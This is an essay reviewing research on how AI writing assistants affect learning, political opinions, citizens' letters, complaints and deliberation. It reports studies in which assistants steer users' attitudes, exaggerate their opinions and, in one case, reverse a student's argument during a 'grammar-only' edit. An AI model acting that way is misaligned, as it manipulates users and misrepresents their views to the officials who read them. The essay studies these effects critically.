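AI can teach mathematics when it shows the working and people have a reason to read it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants. Those who got worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who got no help improved by under 2%. The ChatGPT group's gains were not significantly different from those of people who got help written by human tutors. GPT-5 could have explained each step to Liu's participants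 too, but most of them just wanted the answer.

The control groups also had very different practice. People who rewrote a cover letter alone got no feedback and learned almost nothing in those few minutes. Liu's control group did 11 or 12 problems and saw the correct solution after each wrong answer, which is a good way to learn. Participants who copied correct answers from GPT-5 would rarely have seen that feedback. In terms of the earlier equation, people who used AI for the cover letter gave up a little effort for a much higher learning rate, while those who copied answers gave up most of their effort and got little in return.

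Both could happen to the resident who has a chatbot write to the council. They may learn something about layout from the finished letter, but not how to find reasons that a shopkeeper would accept. If so, people who delegate could send clearer letters but become worse at finding arguments. The fraction and reading experiments can't confirm this, because every question had one right answer and participants never had to persuade anyone who disagreed.

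## Writing political opinions with an AI assistant

Two people who reason equally well can disagree about a street closure, so researchers who study political writing have mostly looked at how AI affects the writer's opinion. If a resident uses an assistant to write to the council, its suggestions might change the resident's mind about the closure. The letter might also misrepresent the resident's view to the council, even if that view hasn't changed. And someone who writes many letters this way might become worse at arguing alone. The main experiments on political writing measured whether opinions were changed or misrepresented, but not whether writers lost skill.

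### Autocomplete that favours one side

Many email programs and word processors offer to finish the user's sentences. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested whether such a tool can change people's opinions when it favours one side (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Science Advances, 2026). In two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote short essays on public issues. Some of them saw suggestions as they typed, from a language model instructed to take one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the model suggested continuing that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants could press tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing.

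In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone, and another had autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people with autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the model's position afterwards, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The average would move that far if almost half the group shifted by one step, for example from "not sure" to the next answer.

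For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The suggestions now came from GPT-4 and leaned left on some topics and right on others. People who saw them moved from their earlier opinions towards the position the suggestions favoured, while people who wrote alone did not move. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment because it compares each person's opinions before and after the task.

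Public reasoning would be pointless if good arguments never changed anyone's mind, so a change of opinion isn't a harm in itself. But the strength of the arguments doesn't seem to account for the whole shift, because the group that read the list of the model's arguments moved less than the people with autocomplete. The comparison is imperfect, since people with autocomplete met the arguments repeatedly as they wrote, while the others saw the list once and may have skimmed it.

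About three-quarters of the participants who had AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have helped against misinformation. Perhaps a warning about bias does little to help writers who still don't know which considerations the suggestions leave out.

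About 30% of the people with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Sterling Williams-Ceci says that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean only that the average shifted when they were included. If their opinions did shift, copying the suggestions can't be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci mentions that people may also adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or find the arguments for one side easier to recall. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations. They also measured opinions soon after the essay, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts for hours or weeks.

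*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same research group, also found the effect. 1,506 Americans replied to an online post asking whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, while the others received suggestions from GPT-3 arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges rated each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

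Laziness explains only part of the model's influence. People who finished quickly were more affected, but the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence task. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. Jakesch and colleagues call the influence "latent persuasion". The tool makes some views easier to express than others, even though nobody composes a message to convince a particular reader.

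The assistant shifted what people wrote (d = 0.5) more than twice as much as what they said they believed (about 0.2). The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that many participants published a view they had not really adopted, so an assistant can misrepresent people's opinions more than it changes them.

### Judging suggestions instead of finding ideas

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how suggestions affect people as they write. The researchers asked 19 people to write about social media with a one-sided assistant, then replayed each session with the writer, pausing to ask what they had been thinking. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The logs show how people in that experiment wrote, but they can't independently confirm its results because they are part of the same data.

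Bhat and colleagues use the term "reactive writing" for judging and extending AI suggestions before forming one's own ideas. In their study, a suggestion appeared about two seconds after the writer stopped typing, often while the writer was working out what to say next. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." Writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, and many kept it if nothing in it seemed wrong. Afterwards they made it their own by shortening it or adding an example from their lives. One participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people all over the world, then wrote about their own experience because they felt a need to explain why they had said it.

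That participant found the reasons after accepting the claim. Flower and Hayes theorize that writers generate ideas by searching their own memory, but here the search began with a sentence from the assistant. Another participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong". Many points on the other side weren't wrong either, but the assistant never suggested them.

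Participants nevertheless felt in control, because they could delete or change anything. One acknowledged having "deviated from my original neutral stance" and was fine with it. Another grew to trust the assistant so much that after about four sentences they began pressing tab without reading the whole suggestion. Participants could reject any idea they saw but had no say in which ideas the assistant showed them. Bhat and colleagues compare this with research on the news media, which influence which topics people think about more easily than the opinions they hold. Three of the 19 participants found the suggestions mainly intrusive, and one of them, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to stop them appearing.

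Judging by the logs, the assistant seems to have changed the work more than it reduced it. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds compared with 269. They had suggestions on the screen for about 110 seconds. From the control group's pauses, the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been on the screen for 72 seconds if that group had had an assistant. So people with an assistant probably spent at least the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging suggestions.

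Participants also wrote about what the assistant suggested. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text people wrote with it. The odds of a topic appearing in an essay were about four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. Even in the words people typed themselves, the odds were 65% higher. Some of this association must come from people's writing shaping the suggestions, because a model that continues a sentence about addiction will naturally suggest something about addiction. But the researchers had assigned the favourable and critical assistants at random, and people with different assistants wrote about clearly different topics. They also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

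This is some of the best evidence for the second link, the premise that delegation removes the exercise writing provides. The resident who accepts a ready-made point about deliveries gets less practice at finding points. They get some practice at judging, which public reasoning also requires, but the participants mostly judged whether they agreed with a suggestion. Few seem to have asked the harder question of whether an argument was sound or would persuade a cyclist. Mercier and Sperber claim that people judge other people's reasons strictly, but this may not hold when those reasons appear in the middle of their own paragraph.

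### How one-sided ordinary assistants are

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided, and the models they used were old by 2026. Keeping the assistant one-sided took extra work in the 2023 experiment, because GPT-3 began to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side. Jakesch and colleagues therefore inserted a hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, telling the model which side to take. An ordinary assistant would have no such instruction and would often help people say what they already thought.

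For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues asked six ordinary models for essays, speeches, letters and other texts about 107 proposals, such as adopting the euro. They collected more than 148,000 responses in the weeks before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. When the request didn't call the proposal good or bad, ChatGPT's model usually wrote a balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, argued only in favour at least half the time on 50 issues, and the Chinese model DeepSeek did so on 38. No model usually argued against any proposal.

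These figures probably exaggerate how one-sided the models are. The researchers' example of a neutral request is for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which is almost a request for a one-sided text. They also used another AI model to classify the texts and had not finished checking its labels against human ones. None of the models was significantly closer to one Swedish party than to another, but they did differ on particular issues. Grok's texts mostly favoured requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged near neutral.

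When the researchers asked for a text arguing that a proposal was a good idea, the models complied 83% to 93% of the time. They complied at least 97% of the time when asked to argue that it was a bad idea. So the resident who asks for a letter against the street closure will almost certainly get one. Someone who hasn't decided and asks for a letter "about" the closure is more open to influence, because the model or the wording of the request may determine which side the letter takes. The experiments with biased autocomplete are most relevant to undecided writers like this.

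Models can also change a position the writer has already stated. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics and told them to improve or rewrite the text while preserving its meaning. The edits still shifted the texts in consistent directions, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. Anyone can download eight of the nine models, and several of those are small, so the largest commercial assistants may behave differently. The software used to measure opinion compares each text with posts by supporters and opponents, so it might score polished, upbeat prose as more supportive even when the position is the same.

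Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to ask what happens when everyone reads edited posts. In the model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and what the people they follow appear to think:

Next opinion = stubbornness × original opinion + (1 − stubbornness) × average opinion in the posts they read

In an invented example, everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 80, so that a person at 50 appears to be at 53. If stubbornness is low (0.2), opinions keep rising as people respond to one another's edited posts, and they settle at about 59, a shift nearly three times as large as the first edit. If stubbornness is high (0.8), they settle just below 51. A small bias can therefore grow as it spreads, but only among people who are easily swayed by what they read. Readers in the model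 also accept each post as its author's real opinion, which they may stop doing as AI-written posts become common.

### What readers conclude about the writer

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) is the largest study of misrepresented opinions. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals from a list of 100 balanced between left and right. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which the researchers had not made biased, then wrote a version from the rating, the list or the paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

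Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and mostly made small changes. When asked which text they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, participants chose the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience probably doesn't explain this, because they had already written a paragraph themselves.

More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers left out the AI versions that writers had liked less than their own, since people would be unlikely to send those. The table shows how the AI versions changed readers' impressions and how acceptable the writers said they would find each change.

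| Impression | Change with AI (points out of 100) | Writers' acceptance (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6) and slightly less angry (−3.7), and were much more likely to take them for educated, well-paid native speakers of English. All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same way. The changes were about half as large when the model had the writer's full paragraph rather than only a rating or a list of reasons. So writing the text first and having AI improve it, much as Fourie recommends, seems to reduce the misrepresentation but not prevent it.

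An extra 4.5 points of extremity would be hard to notice in a single letter. It matters more if thousands of letters shift in the same direction, because readers would think the public is more divided than it is.

The AI-assisted writers also seemed more alike. Readers' ratings varied less for AI-assisted paragraphs than for people's own on 22 of the 29 qualities they rated. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident were rated about 18 points more confident with AI, while those who had already seemed confident gained about 3. Some of that difference is probably an artefact, because a paragraph that happened to get harsh raters would look better in any second version. The narrower spread of ratings is harder to attribute to an artefact. A councillor who reads 50 letters about the street closure can normally tell who is mildly annoyed from who expects to lose their shop, but couldn't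 if all the writers sounded equally confident.

AI can also make the opinions themselves more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that language models mainly reproduce mainstream, socially acceptable opinions, and that their output may vary less than the views of a real group of people. The most serious loss for public reasoning would be unusual reasons, such as an objection that only one resident on the street would have thought of.

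A smaller experiment seems to contradict the finding on extremity. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. The 27 who had it write much of the text were 69% more likely than people without AI to produce an essay that took neither side. They also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

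The results are consistent if a model's text depends on how much the writer tells it. The British participants always supplied at least a rating, which the models turned into a confident argument. Someone who gives the model only the essay question may get a survey of both sides. People without a firm view may also have relied on the chatbot more, in which case their essays would have been more neutral anyway. In either case, a reader could misjudge the writer's opinion.

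Abdulhai and colleagues also had models revise 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, about self-driving cars. One student wrote that because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, perhaps America was not ready for such cars. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, and removed the "perhaps". The models also received comments on each essay from a teacher-like expert, so some of their larger changes may reflect those comments. But this change reversed the student's reason, and a writer who expected only grammar corrections could easily miss it.

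### Disclaimers, instructions and filters

Röttger and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the distortion. They tested pop-up disclaimers on 669 new writers, showing them before the writers edited the AI text and again before they chose between the two versions. Some disclaimers warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it.

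The researchers go a little too far in concluding that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept AI versions of their opinions. A person can believe that AI tends to exaggerate and still miss the exaggeration in a particular paragraph, just as the people in the autocomplete experiments knew about the bias and were influenced anyway. A more informative test would show writers how strangers had rated both paragraphs and then let them choose.

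The next study, with 769 writers, tried to change the AI text itself. Adding an instruction to preserve the strength of the writer's opinion reduced the exaggeration only from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could be due to chance. (The starting figure was higher than in the main study because the models worked only from lists of reasons, where the exaggeration had been worst.)

Filtering the assistant's paragraphs worked better. The researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two reward models, which score text. One predicted how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph. The other used a writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme readers would find the paragraph the writer would have written alone. The assistant then wrote several candidates, and the system chose the one whose predicted score was closest to the writer's, penalizing exaggeration more than toning down. This cut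 the exaggeration by more than half, to 3.4 points.

The filter also reduced how often writers preferred the AI text to their own, from 59% of cases to 49%. The less extreme paragraphs seemed less confident, clear and knowledgeable, and writers like those qualities. Readers tend to associate those qualities with extremity, so a company that wanted its assistant to represent users faithfully would have to offer one they liked less. This is discouraging, since companies have little reason to do that unless customers or regulators demand it.

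Readers also respond to the more impressive text. In one experiment, 802 people decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's writer. The money would triple, and the writer could supposedly return some of it. On average, participants entrusted 1.6 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. In another experiment, with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone.

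Both advantages were largest where AI had changed readers' impressions most. AI-assisted paragraphs were no more persuasive than human ones when distortion was low, but 2.9 points more persuasive when it was high. Röttger and colleagues think this suggests that distortion specifically causes the effects. But their measure of distortion counts every change in readers' impressions, including gains in clarity and information. The pairs with the most distortion probably had weak original paragraphs, and readers may have found a better-written argument more convincing. That would not be harmful if the arguments were sound and the writer agreed with them.

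### Whether AI states an opinion better than its holder

A defender of AI assistance could say that the word "distortion" is unfair, because some people have firm, well-considered views but write badly. If the resident feels strongly about the street closure but can't express this, a more forceful letter would represent their view more accurately than the one they wrote. The writers' own judgments partly support this reply. Of those who preferred the AI version, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. They were in a good position to judge, because they could compare both versions and had just spent time thinking about the question.

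That 52% is only about a third of all cases, since many writers preferred their own text, had no preference or liked the AI version for other reasons. There is also more direct evidence against the reply. Röttger and colleagues asked both writers and readers some of the same questions about the writers, such as how confident the writers were, and found that readers' impressions were less accurate with AI than without it. Some people surely were better represented with AI, but readers on the whole learned more about what writers thought from the writers' own clumsier paragraphs.

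The text may also have influenced the writers' judgement. People in the *Reactive Writers* interviews happily accepted points they agreed with but hadn't thought of, and some took fluent prose as a sign of expertise. A person who reads a persuasive version of their opinion may decide that this is what they meant all along. Röttger and colleagues did not check whether opinions changed in this way. If opinions did change, asking writers whether they are satisfied could not distinguish a changed opinion from a well-expressed one.

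A letter gives reasons as well as a position. An AI version can state the resident's opposition accurately but support it with traffic figures the resident has never looked at. The British study did not test whether writers could defend the paragraphs they chose.

Naaman told Science News that he now uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he at least knows the idea started with him. This should help prevent AI from changing writers' opinions, although the autocomplete experiments didn't test it. It would do less to prevent AI from misrepresenting those opinions, since every participant in the British study wrote down their own thoughts first and most still preferred the AI version.

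It might help most with skill, but these experiments had participants write only one to three short texts in a single sitting, and nobody tested how well they argued afterwards. Public debate can suffer even if writers lose no skill. A resident who argues as well as ever but sends the assistant's version may leave the council with a wrong idea of what people on the street want.

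## Complaints, public comments and letters to legislators written with AI

In most experiments so far, researchers decided who could write with AI. Outside experiments, people decide for themselves, and ChatGPT's logs give some idea of how they use it. Lira and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which writing accounted for 24% of all messages and 40% of work-related messages. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked the chatbot to change existing text rather than produce something new. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute concludes that for the average professional, ChatGPT is "less of a ghostwriter" and more of an editor.

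This is only partly reassuring. Asking AI to correct your own text isn't delegation, but the two-thirds also includes summaries and translations. In a more detailed breakdown, writing made up 28% of all messages, and requests to edit or criticise a text made up 10.6%, a little over a third of the writing. Counting messages is also a poor way to measure delegation, because someone may send ten to polish a paragraph and only one to get a whole letter.

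These figures go up to the middle of 2025. In Gallup's October 2025 survey, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 28 said they had used AI for writing in the past month, though this figure doesn't separate drafting from editing either. Much of this writing is email and homework. Complaints, comments on proposed rules and letters to legislators are a small part of it, but they matter most for public reasoning.

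### Estimating how many complaints involve AI

It is hard to tell whether a particular letter came from a chatbot, but easier to estimate the share of AI text in a large batch. Suppose "additionally" appears in 2% of sentences in complaints written before ChatGPT and in 12% of sentences in complaints written by a chatbot. If the word now appears in 4% of sentences, about a fifth of them probably came from AI, because 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. The real method uses many words and finds the share that best fits all of them.

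A Stanford-led team applied this method to 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American agency that handles disputes with banks and lenders. By late 2024, AI had written or substantially changed about 18% of their text. The share was up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. AI use rose quickly after ChatGPT came out and then levelled off.

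The share was higher in urban areas than in rural ones (about 18% compared with 11%). It was slightly higher in areas with less education (20% compared with 17%), the opposite of what usually happens with new technology. But these are averages for whole areas, so the people using AI in the less-educated areas may have been the better-educated residents. The method also can't distinguish a complaint that a chatbot wrote from one that it heavily edited.

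Reports from 2026 suggest that AI use has kept growing, at least in Britain and Ireland. Lewis (2026) reports in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* that Rhondda Cynon Taf council in Wales noticed more complaints about its social services that were probably written with AI. According to Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian article on British public bodies, a senior caseworker for a Labour MP thinks half the emails the office receives involve AI, and finds the AI ones slower and more tiring to deal with. Such estimates are rough because staff are guessing from the style. They may miss good AI letters and wrongly suspect people who write formally.

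### Comments in other people's names

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators, posing as constituents with views on issues such as gun control. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's. A reply doesn't mean an email persuaded anyone, since many offices send standard answers. But staff evidently either didn't recognise GPT-3's emails or didn't much mind them, and the models of 2026 write far better.

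In June 2025, the board of Southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Most items on the board's agenda attract a handful of comments, but the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report republished by GovTech. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

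The agency's staff grew suspicious because the volume was unusual, several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether they knew about the messages. Of the five who replied, two had sent the letters and three knew nothing about them.

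Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were false, though three out of five is alarming. People who had never heard of the campaign may have been more likely to reply because the question surprised them, or less likely because it looked like a scam. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so about one genuine response for every 25 people would have been enough to produce 20,000 messages.

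It isn't clear that AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it sells AI tools for personalising messages. Environmental groups doubt the denial. The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders thought they almost certainly influenced the board, but almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a court challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

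The board sent the rules back to a committee. By March 2026, the agency was considering a secure portal for comments and a more aggressive way of checking those it already had. State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, as CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes. ("Astroturf" is fake grassroots support.)

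Similar complaints have come from the San Francisco Bay Area, where air regulators received dozens of emails calling for studies of the economic impact of their rules. The Sierra Club (2026), which campaigns for such rules, has publicised the case. Ten of the supposed senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent the emails. The campaign used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, but again it is unclear whether AI wrote the emails. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

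If the allegations are true, these campaigns harm public debate without making anyone worse at reasoning. A person whose name appears on a letter they never saw has not delegated any writing, so they have lost no practice. The campaigns would do the same damage even if everyone argued well, and an organiser with a mailing list and a template could run them without AI.

Some letters are harder to classify. Tax Research UK's blog post *AI, and letters to your MP* (2026) gives readers a prompt for ChatGPT. The reader fills in a name and address, and the chatbot identifies their MP and turns one of the blog's posts into a tailored letter. The reader has consented and presumably agrees with the post, but both the reasons and the wording come from somebody else. The same is true of the form letters that campaigners have long handed out, but an MP's office could recognise those as one campaign because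 they were identical. Tailored letters look as if each sender wrote their own.

### Who gets heard

AI removes some obstacles for people who want to write their own letters. Officials expect complaints in a certain form and language, which is hard for someone who left school early, has dyslexia or is writing in a third language. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) describes research by Sang and Bae, who found that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT and that these complaints tend to fare better. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that language models similarly lower barriers for scientists who are not native English speakers.

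AI also tells people where to complain. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before. The office believes that part of the rise is due to AI tools suggesting the Ombudsman to people who ask for help. The inquiries it opened rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492, so the share of complaints leading to an inquiry fell from about 18% to 14%. This may be because more complaints were weak or concerned matters the Ombudsman can't investigate.

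In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts from 2008 to 2025. People without a lawyer filed 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT and 16.9% afterwards. Their share had been almost flat for years and then rose by about three percentage points a year. Other changes may have contributed, but the rise remained after adjustments for the pandemic, the type of case and the court district.

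Cohen-Sasson looked for AI use in complaints from civil rights cases and one other large category by scoring their writing style. About 14% of the complaints written without a standard court form since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI, after allowing for false alarms. The flagged complaints cited far more legal authorities, but judges dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often.

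This may be because AI encouraged people to file weak cases that they would otherwise have dropped, rather than because it made anyone's case worse. But it does show that a document can look more like a lawyer's without having a better argument. A resident who asks a chatbot to object to the street closure may get four planning policies and a paragraph about traffic law, when the strongest point was that a neighbour cannot walk far.

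### What effort used to tell officials

A long, careful letter used to show that the writer cared enough to spend an evening on it and had probably thought about the problem. Now a chatbot can write one in a minute. No study seems to have measured how this has changed officials' judgement of letters, but economists have measured something similar among employers.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as programming. Each bid includes a short cover letter. In April 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a letter to match the job advertisement. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Using data on 5.8 million bids from before and after the change, the researchers measured how closely each letter's keywords matched the advertisement.

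Access to the button raised the tailoring of workers' letters by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most, so good and bad writers became harder to tell apart. Access may also have made employers slightly more likely to contact a worker, but that result was not robust.

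Employers could then learn little from how well a letter was tailored. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%, and the correlation with getting an offer became negative. The fall was immediate, and it was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site and so knew what letters used to look like. Employers instead gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which depend on past jobs. Cui and colleagues point out that this could favour established workers over newcomers, although total hiring and wages did not change noticeably.

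People who still wrote their own letters were affected too, because tailoring also became less valuable in letters written without the button. Some of those letters may have come from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. If officials respond in the same way, a resident who spends an evening on a letter will get no more credit than one who spends a minute. Officials might then rely more on people they already know, on organisations, or on whoever can attend a weekday afternoon meeting. That would undo some of the access AI provides, since the people it helps to write often can't attend.

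The parallel with cover letters is imperfect, because an employer reads a cover letter mainly to learn about the applicant, while a council reads a letter largely for the information in it. A report that the closure would block the only ramp into a clinic is useful however little effort went into it, and an official can check the ramp. Effort matters more when officials want to know how strongly people feel. AI also makes this harder to judge by making writers sound more certain than they are.

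Complaints to Ireland's Data Protection Commission surged as people used AI to compile them, and the commissioners now ask for "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). This is a sensible response because short letters save staff time and make polish less important. They also help people who struggle to write at length, with or without AI.

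### Whether these people would have written anyway

A citizen who delegates a letter loses practice only if they would otherwise have written it themselves. The court records suggest many would not have. After ChatGPT came out, people without lawyers filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter, up from 4,152. Cases filed by lawyers fell by only about 1,000, so most of the extra cases probably came from people who would not have sued at all. Anyone who would have hired a lawyer hasn't lost practice either, because the lawyer would have written the complaint. The flagged complaints also came more often from people with no earlier case in Cohen-Sasson's sample, so habitual litigants writing faster do not account for all of them.

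Nobody has comparable records for letters to councils and MPs. Such records would need to include the total number of letters over time as well as the share written with AI, as an invented example shows. Suppose an office used to receive 100 letters a month, all written without AI, and now receives 150, half of them written with AI. If nobody has given up writing and nobody new writes unaided, the 75 unaided letters mean that 25 of the original writers have switched to AI. The other 50 AI letters, two-thirds of those written with AI, come from people who wouldn't have written before, so they involve no lost practice. If the total had stayed at 100, every AI letter would have replaced one that somebody used to write unaided. We therefore can't infer much about skill from the caseworker's estimate that half the emails involve AI unless we also know how much the total has grown.

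People who switch to AI may also hand over nearly all of the writing. Workers on Freelancer.com could edit the AI's letter before sending it, but most changed little or nothing. Workers whose earlier writing was good spent longer editing, and letters that got more editing were more likely to win an offer.

How much practice residents lose by using AI to write to the council depends on how often they would otherwise write themselves. Most rarely write, so they lose little. The secretary of a residents' association, who writes every month and has to answer the council's replies, loses much more. Few people do this, but their neighbours depend on them to find mistakes in, for example, traffic figures.

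## AI in citizens' assemblies and other deliberation

Most people get almost no practice at public argument, but a citizens' assembly gives a few of them a lot at once. Organisers randomly select members, usually between 50 and 200, so that the group broadly resembles the population. The members study a public question together and agree on recommendations. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. The paper comes from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes such processes.

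If the town council put the street closure to an assembly, the members might start by reading a briefing and questioning a traffic engineer, a shopkeeper and someone who cannot walk far. They would then discuss the closure in small groups, with a facilitator to encourage quiet members to speak and help the group through conflict. Anyone who said deliveries would suffer might get an immediate answer from a cyclist across the table, much as Kuhn and Crowell's pupils did from their opponents. Finally, they would have to write something that most of them could support.

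It is less clear how long the benefits last. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which participants learned facts, moderated their views and felt more able to influence politics. They also cite a 2024 study by the political scientist James Fishkin and others as evidence that deliberation lastingly reduces hostility between supporters of different parties. But *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the research on assemblies as mixed, because some studies found that members later took part in politics more and others found that they took part less. None of these outcomes directly measures reasoning, since someone may dislike their opponents less for months without getting better at answering their arguments.

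### Seven skills and the tools that might replace them

Chwalisz and colleagues call the skills that assembly members use "deliberative muscles" because they believe the skills weaken without exercise. They classify AI tools by what happens to a skill when the tool is gone, an idea they take from the scientist David Krakauer. People who have trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus complements the skill. A tool competes with a skill if people are worse at the skill once the tool is gone. The table gives examples for each of the seven skills.

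| Skill | AI that would replace the exercise | AI that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Infers members' opinions from their demographic data | Asks members what they value and where they are unsure |
| Reasoning | Weighs the evidence for them | Turns a long briefing into a podcast or video |
| Dialogue | Drafts what a member will say | Translates speech as people talk |
| Vulnerability (sharing feelings, tolerating conflict) | Softens harsh remarks before anyone hears them | Points out a strong objection the group has ignored |
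| Collaboration | Summarises the discussion and presents the result as the group's view | Writes a first summary for members to correct |
| Imagination | Supplies the possible futures | Finds places that have tried something similar |
| Facilitation | Decides who speaks and when | Reminds a novice facilitator who has not spoken |

Facilitators seem especially protective of the stage when members sort their ideas into themes. One told the researchers that this was "the heart of the process", and others had felt the group lose energy when AI did it. But an assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, shows why organisers want such tools. Its 40 members deliberated in seven languages, and AI produced summaries in each member's own language, which a facilitator checked. Without translation, some members could hardly have taken part, so AI was not replacing practice in deliberation that they would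 otherwise have had.

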